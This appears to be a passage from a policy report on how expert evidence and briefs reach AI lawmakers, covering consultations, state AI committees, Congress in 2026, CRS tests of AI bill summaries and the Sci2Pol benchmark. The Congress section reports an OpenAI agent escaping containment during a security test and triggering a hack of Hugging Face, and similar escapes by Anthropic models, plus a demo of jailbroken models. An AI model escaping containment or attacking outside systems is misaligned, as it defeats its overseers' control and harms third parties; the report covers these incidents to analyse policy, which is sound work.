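The American consultation on open-weight models had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In its report to the White House, the agency mentioned that it had asked for comments but did not show what difference they made.

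Australia did more. It held meetings around the country as well as taking submissions, then published a response that linked particular concerns to planned measures. It set up a temporary expert group after submissions asked for specialist oversight, and it answered points from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous member of the public. Aaronson and Moreno still put Australia in the same category as the other two. That seems harsh, although the expert group lasted only until September 2024, and a government can easily credit the public with the idea for an advisory group it was already planning.

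The complaint that less than 1 per cent of each population took part is less useful for judging influence, because one good submission can change a rule when ten thousand form letters may not. A better test is to compare the draft with the final text and look for changes that someone had asked for.

Even that test can mislead, as the US AI Action Plan shows. The White House invited comments in February 2025, received more than 10,000 and published the plan in July. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. This match doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the plan, because the president had ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI before anyone sent a comment. With 10,000 submissions, almost any plan would also match some of them. More convincing evidence would be a provision that the administration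 had not previously favoured and that only a few people had requested.

### The risks state committees took up

Many US states have set up committees to study AI and advise on policy. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 that had published one. They compared the risks in these reports with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents.

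| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfair discrimination** | 63% | 61% |
| **False or misleading information** | 37% | 44% |
| **AI working less well for some groups** | 17% | 50% |
| **Lack of transparency** | 33% | 50% |
| **Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm** | 57% | 16% |
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 25% | 11% |
| **AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes** | 48% | 0% |

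The committees covered bias and misinformation about as often as researchers did, but none mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own. Only three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The paper's text gives 13 per cent, which doesn't match any whole number of reports.) The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks.

Part of the gap arises because the catalogue draws on documents written to classify AI risks, which naturally list more risks than the committees' reports. Some committees had a much narrower job, such as advising on how state agencies should use AI, and South Dakota's also dealt with children's access to the internet. Most of the reports date from 2023 or 2024, and Vermont's from 2020, before much of the laboratory evidence on deceptive models existed.

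The people the committees heard from may also have influenced which risks their reports covered. New Jersey's committee had 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. If no one involved worked on loss of control, that may help explain why the report left it out. But Migineishvili and colleagues did not test whether committees with different witnesses named different risks.

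The recommendations were often too vague for their effects to be traced. Georgia's committee wanted legislators to keep up "efforts to monitor and update state law", but did not name any law that needed changing. If Georgia later passes an AI law, nobody will be able to tell whether this recommendation contributed to it.

The reports are also poor predictors of what legislators do next. California's 2023 report did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but two years later the state passed SB 53, which requires companies to report some cases of loss of control and of models deceiving their developers.

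### Uses of the International AI Safety Report

Peter Kyle's speech in Munich, which warned of danger from AI models themselves, remains the clearest case of a minister citing the International AI Safety Report. This use of the report was probably symbolic, because it supported a concern ministers already had. The British government had set up an institute to test for such dangers in 2023, before the first full edition was published.

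Lord Leong's reply to the debate of 8 January 2026 may be a case of conceptual use. He said that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". That is close to the report's evidence dilemma, but he did not name the report, and civil servants could have had the same idea without it.

Campaigners also use the report. García Martínez mentions it in briefings as an authority on loss of control and quotes Kyle's speech alongside it, so a finding can pass from scientists to a minister and then to a campaign to persuade other politicians. Speakers in the two Lords debates did not cite the report, and instead quoted company heads, famous scientists and the government's own AI Security Institute.

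A clear example of instrumental use would be a minister drafting a rule and citing one of the report's findings as the reason. Such cases are hard to find, partly because the report contains no recommendations for officials to copy, so it could shape many decisions without any of its wording appearing in them.

### Congress in 2026

Events in 2026 repeatedly drew the US Congress's attention to AI risk. On 22 April, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security let members of the House try AI models without safeguards. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* that the chair of the Homeland Security Committee asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Several members told reporters they were alarmed.

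On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills that House members had proposed by 23 July. One would let federal officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, and the other would require independent security audits.

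In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. People close to Senate negotiations said his resignation was the main reason for a new bipartisan safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

The breach probably did more than the demonstration to produce the July bills. The demonstration was about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, while the shutdown bill deals with models that act in ways their developers did not intend. The bill also appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure and three months after the demonstration.

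But some of the ideas predated the events. California's legislature had already passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ted Lieu, the new bill's Democratic sponsor, had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. In the Senate, Mark Warner had proposed before OpenAI's disclosure that the government test powerful models. Aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the Senate talks built on a bill that two of the negotiators, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, had got through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation may still have given the senators a reason to return to that bill.

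In Kingdon's terms, the problem was now visible and several proposals existed, but the politics were unfavourable. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that companies could regulate themselves. Supporters of regulation were also divided. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI favoured the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. By mid-September no bill had enough support to pass.

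Meanwhile, briefings became more common. OpenAI emailed congressional offices to ask for a safety law, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for colleagues to hear from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligence, as ControlAI wants. The group says on its website that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, but there is no public evidence that Sanders got the idea from ControlAI rather than from Hinton or someone else.

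On 19 November, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven were Republicans, which is notable given the president's views. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the founders said they were responding to the Hugging Face breach and similar escapes by Anthropic's models. They did not credit a brief, but they published a one-page paper and promised to bring in outside experts to brief members. In this case the incidents created the demand for briefings, and earlier briefings had at most prepared some of the members for them.

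### A law that began with an expert report

California's SB 53 is the best example of a law on AI risk traceable to an expert document. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, the governor asked a group of experts to advise on the most advanced AI models. In their June 2025 report, they recommended transparency about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, expanded SB 53 to require safety frameworks and incident reports, and said publicly that he was following the group's recommendations. Legislators credited the group by name in the law's opening section.

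The text, the timing and the sponsor's own account all show that this is instrumental use. It is less clear what the experts added. SB 1047 had already included incident reporting with a 72-hour deadline, so Wiener did not need the report for the idea. The report probably gave him political cover, because a governor who has asked for advice finds it awkward to veto a bill that follows it. The experts also had an advantage over people who write unrequested briefs, because the governor who would decide whether to sign the law had asked for their report.

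## What changes when officials and authors use AI to read and write briefs?

Most trials of policy briefs took place before officials had AI tools at work, so they tested briefs that people wrote and read themselves. Now a staffer may paste a brief into a chatbot and read only the answer, and the author may have used the same chatbot to draft the brief.

### How many officials use AI?

In 2026 the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI about level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42 per cent), writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40 per cent) and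 brainstorming (34 per cent). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69 per cent compared with 57 per cent).

If 60 per cent of respondents use AI daily and only 27 per cent say it informs their views, then at least 33 per cent use it daily without saying it informs their views. Some may only use it to tidy their prose. But a staffer who asks a chatbot for background before a meeting has probably let the answer shape their view, whether or not they would say so in a survey.

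Penta describes the research as proprietary, and it sells AI services, so it has some interest in a rising number. Axios doesn't explain how Penta found its respondents. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, from the newsletter First Branch Forecast, points out that Congress discourages its staff from answering surveys. Many of the 2,060 respondents may therefore work in agencies. The published results don't show how many officials use AI to read documents that other people send them, which is what someone writing a brief would most want to know.

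Other figures are hard to compare with these. In Penta's slides from June 2025, background research was at 29 per cent, but the top use was translation, at 51 per cent, which suggests that many of those respondents were not American. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), which drew on a commercial panel, found that 96 per cent of Washington "policy insiders" use AI daily. The gap between that figure and Penta's six in ten shows how much the results depend on who is surveyed.

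Comparable figures for governments outside the United States are scarce. Below the federal level, there are figures on training. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that the nonprofit she founded had trained over 125,000 public servants in AI and innovation, but people who take a course don't necessarily use what they learned.

AI use varies widely across Congress. The House started with 40 ChatGPT Plus licences in April 2023 and at first allowed the tool only for research and evaluation, according to the Brennan Center. By June 2026 the House had approved ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, while the Senate had approved all but Claude. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff, says in Tews's *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026) that some members have banned AI from their offices and that many staffers have never written a prompt.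 Others rely on it heavily. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that one congresswoman's office sent the Rules Committee an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded", and that she explained that "most staff" use AI.

### The Congressional Research Service's test

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has run the largest known official test of AI summaries, though it used bills, not briefs. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed.

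CRS had good reason to hope for more. According to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*, it has 12 people to summarise bills, and members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress by May.

The four standards for a summary of a bill were accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Public accounts of the test don't include a pass mark for any of these. If a summary had to meet all four, passing was harder than meeting any single standard. A model that met each standard 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four less than 3 per cent of the time.

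CRS has not publicly named the six models, but some of them were probably models from 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reports that in March 2024 CRS was developing five generative models for bill summaries. A month later, CRS's interim director, Newlen (2024), told appropriators that it was also evaluating older machine-learning methods and still working out what accuracy to expect. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a result averaged over two years is weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 perform.

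The average may also hide one model that did better than the rest. Newlen, now acting Librarian of Congress, told a 2026 budget hearing that CRS had found "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps*. But if each model wrote 500 summaries and a single model produced every one that passed, its success rate would still be under 18 per cent, leaving analysts with most of the work.

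The test most needs a comparison with people. If graders had also marked summaries by CRS's own analysts, without knowing who wrote them, the results would help show whether the models failed partly because the standards were strict. CRS also had a stake in the result. Its staff do the work that the models would take over, and the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) requests $5.4 million for a secure AI platform, including $1.6 million and five posts for CRS.

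The 3 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to briefs. Much of a typical bill consists of instructions to change words in other laws, so a model has to know those laws to explain what the bill does. A good brief, by contrast, already has its main point in plain language at the top.

A test at the research institute RAND comes closer to what officials do with a long report. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave AI systems claims about policy reports and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. The systems chose from six categories, which distinguish, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from one that the report doesn't support at all. They were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score about 17 per cent if the categories were equally common,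 so the systems understood a good deal, and some of their mistakes may have been between neighbouring categories. But an official checking whether a report supports a claim needs greater accuracy. The researchers recommend trying newer reasoning models, which might provide it.

Some results are more favourable, but they are based on less evidence. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) calls its results "promising" after researchers had ChatGPT and Grok analyse a defence bill and suggest improvements. However, the researchers used only one bill, and producing detailed notes is easier than producing notes that pass CRS's review.

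CRS has since scaled back its plans. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that AI might first identify which bills are heading for a vote, so analysts can summarise those. CRS also plans to spend 12 months comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. At the current pace, the companies will probably replace the models being tested before the comparison ends.

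### Can a model write a policy brief?

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of how well AI models turn a scientific paper into a policy brief. The team collected 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief on the same research. Most came from *Nature* journals on energy, climate, cities and sustainability, and the rest from a journal of health sociology.

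The benchmark has 18 tasks. In four, the model continues a passage or puts its sentences in order. Two test understanding, and four require summaries of parts of a paper. In five, the model writes a section of the brief or the whole brief, and in the last three it checks whether a claim or a recommendation follows from the evidence.

A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the writing against the original paper and the experts' brief. For a whole brief it scores four qualities:

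- **Context**: whether the brief includes the key findings, methods and background without padding.
- **Invented claims**: whether the paper supports every number and every statement about cause.
- **Readability**: whether the text is concise, well organised and suitable for policymakers.
- **Actionability**: whether the recommendations are concrete and tied to the evidence.

Wu and colleagues designed this scoring because the usual automatic measures worked badly. One gave high marks to briefs with whole sections missing, and another took marks off for harmless rephrasing.

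Grok 3 did best of the 13 models in the test, with 77.0 out of 100 overall and 86.7 on the five writing tasks. GPT-4o scored 72.1 and 76.4. In the examples that experts reviewed, models left out important findings, invented numbers, wrote too technically and made vague recommendations.

The team then fine-tuned three smaller models, that is, trained them further on examples of the task. To find examples, the researchers searched 5.6 million policy documents for ones that cited three papers or fewer, and used OpenAI's o3 model to pick out those that centred on a single paper. That left 639 pairs, each with a paper and a policy document, and o3 rewrote each policy document to resemble an expert's brief. The table gives the models' scores before and after fine-tuning.

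| Model | All 18 tasks | Summarising | Writing briefs and sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 56.6 → 64.3 | 64.4 → 78.3 | 65.8 → 77.6 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 68.5 → 71.6 | 71.8 → 84.2 | 77.3 → 78.6 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 71.4 → 73.4 | 74.6 → 86.4 | 84.8 → 81.5 |

All three models improved overall after training, and Wu and colleagues emphasise that the largest overtook DeepSeek-V3, a model about 25 times its size. But its lead was less than a tenth of a point, well within the margin of error. On the writing tasks, which were the purpose of the work, only the smallest model clearly improved. The largest scored slightly lower than before, perhaps by chance, and almost five points below DeepSeek-V3. Most of the overall gain came from better summaries.

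All 13 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing which parts of the job were hard.

### What an AI grader can miss

The grader in Sci2Pol checks a brief against one paper, so if the paper is wrong, a brief that repeats the error gets full marks. A brief for a senator also has to draw on costs, existing law and the views of the people affected, which the grader doesn't check. In that respect, the benchmark's briefs are closer to evidence summaries.

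Whether a recommendation is actionable also depends on what its reader can do. An AI grader can check that the recommendation names an agency and a date, but it can't detect that the agency lacks the legal power to act or that the bill died last week unless someone supplies that information.

AI models may favor the same styles and miss the same flaws too. One model polished the training examples and another graded the results, so the fine-tuned models may have learned a style that AI graders score highly. Wu and colleagues examined the grader's reliability, and political scientists on the team checked the test questions by hand. But the political scientists were not officials, and the zoning study showed that officials can find a brief clear and still see no strong reason to act on it.

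Some tools help with research before the writing starts. *PolicyPulse* (Colby, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents one that sorts Reddit discussions into themes, with quotations for use in a brief. The tool found 11 of the 15 themes in an official report on climate change and 16 of the 19 in a survey report on children and social media. Eleven policy experts tried it for 10 to 15 minutes and found on average two more themes than with their own methods. They also worried about verifying the quotations and not knowing who had written them. A hostile reader can easily dismiss an anonymous post, though it may make a vivid opening for a brief.

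### A two-page brief in five lines

Nobody appears to have published a test of what a model keeps when it shortens a policy brief to a few lines, so we can only infer what it is likely to lose. Two short accounts of the CRS hearing give some idea. An AI-generated summary on Citizen Portal calls the director of CRS "the witness" and "the representative". A digest on Govly's page *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), which may or may not be AI-generated, dates the hearing a day late, changes "less than 3%" to "about 3%" and omits the number of bills and the length of the test. Two examples can't show how common such errors are. These ones are minor, but they affect the speaker's identity, the date and the limits of the evidence, which are all easy to lose from a brief.

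Suppose a senator's assistant pastes in the sample brief on incident reporting from earlier and asks for five lines. This invented answer is a plausible result:

> 1. The state should require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.
> 2. New York requires reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.
> 3. Early reports would help the state respond if a model escapes monitoring.
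> 4. The technology committee should add New York's reporting rules to its bill.
> 5. Developers would pay the running costs.

The model kept the request, the comparison between states and the committee's task. A model is most likely to keep these parts because the author put the request in the title, the opening and the action section.

The first line no longer limits the rule to developers of the most powerful models, so the senator may think it covers every company that sells AI. The second describes New York's rule in the present tense, although it doesn't start until January 2027. The committee's March deadline is missing, as is the objection that three days may be too short. The senator may now hear that objection first from a lobbyist.

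The most serious loss is the sentence "Nobody knows yet which deadline works better," which appeared once, in the middle of a paragraph. Without that sentence or the option of waiting for California's first summary of incidents, the senator cannot know that better evidence may be weeks away.

If the author's name appears only in a logo or a footer, the assistant may not copy it into the model with the rest of the text. Since officials rate the same text differently under different names, losing the name would tend to help authors they distrust and hurt those they trust. An official might give a fair hearing to an argument from the other side's think tank, but might also accept a company's claims about a law that would bind it, without knowing where they came from.

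Summaries written by people lose caveats too, as the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report did on loss of control. But anyone can check a published summary, and its authors can correct it. A brief's author never sees what a chatbot told a senator's aide, and another aide may get a different answer. Because answers can vary, the Columbia Journalism Review ran every request five times when it tested AI tools on summaries.

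Authors can make an AI summary less likely to drop a caveat by putting it in the same sentence as the claim, rather than in a separate one: "From January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, though nobody knows yet whether this works better than California's 15 days." A model could still cut the second half. Authors can also put the organisation's name in the first line of the text as well as in the logo. They can then paste the brief into the tools that officials use, ask several times for a five-line summary, and rewrite whatever the summaries keep leaving out.

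### Fewer briefs, or far more?

Some people expect AI to make briefs less necessary. First Branch Forecast explains that congressional staff work under great time pressure and rarely search several websites for research, and that even CRS reports can be too long for them. The newsletter suggests that AI could become the single place where they get answers from all these sources. A staffer who can use AI to find what a long scientific review says about cyberattacks has less need for a two-page digest of it. Representative Keith Self's staff have gone further and built a tool that summarises new bills and recommends tactics for the House floor, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

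This argument is convincing for briefs that only report findings, provided AI answers become more reliable than those in RAND's test, but less so for briefs that recommend action. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations to governments, so a model that tells a senator how to act on it has to get the recommendation, and the judgment behind it, from somewhere else. A senator who has never wondered whether AI developers should report incidents also won't ask a chatbot about it, and briefs exist largely to raise such questions.

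Others instead expect easier drafting to flood offices with briefs. House offices already had hundreds of emails a day to sort before AI let anyone produce a tidy two-page brief in a minute. A clear layout and correct format used to be weak evidence of an author's effort, but they no longer are. Officials would then have more reason to rely on names they know. Donfried made this argument for CRS at the hearing, saying its staff would matter more in an "increasingly unreliable information landscape". She was defending her agency's budget, but the reasoning is sound.

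Neither side has much evidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether offices receive more briefs than in 2022 or open fewer of them. Penta's survey fits the first expectation slightly better, since officials now rate AI and experts as about equally influential on their views. If a flood of text were already driving officials back to people they trust, experts might have ranked above AI.

Offices could receive more briefs while staff use AI to sort and shorten them, so a person would read fewer of them in full. Staff are especially likely to put a brief from outside government through a chatbot because it contains nothing secret. Legis1 notes that they can't put confidential material into the free versions. Authors whom nobody in the office knows would lose the most, while those who can explain their case in a meeting would gain. Personal contact would then be an even larger advantage than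 it was in the older studies.

The companies that make AI tools also have a stake in AI laws. A senator who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a 72-hour reporting rule is using a product of a company that the rule would bind. The CRS test did assess summaries for objectivity, but its published results don't show whether models treat bills about their own makers differently from other bills. Researchers could easily check this by giving several companies' models the same bills and having people grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. Until someone does, an aide working on an AI bill has good reason to ask models from two rival companies and to read the original brief before the senator quotes it.
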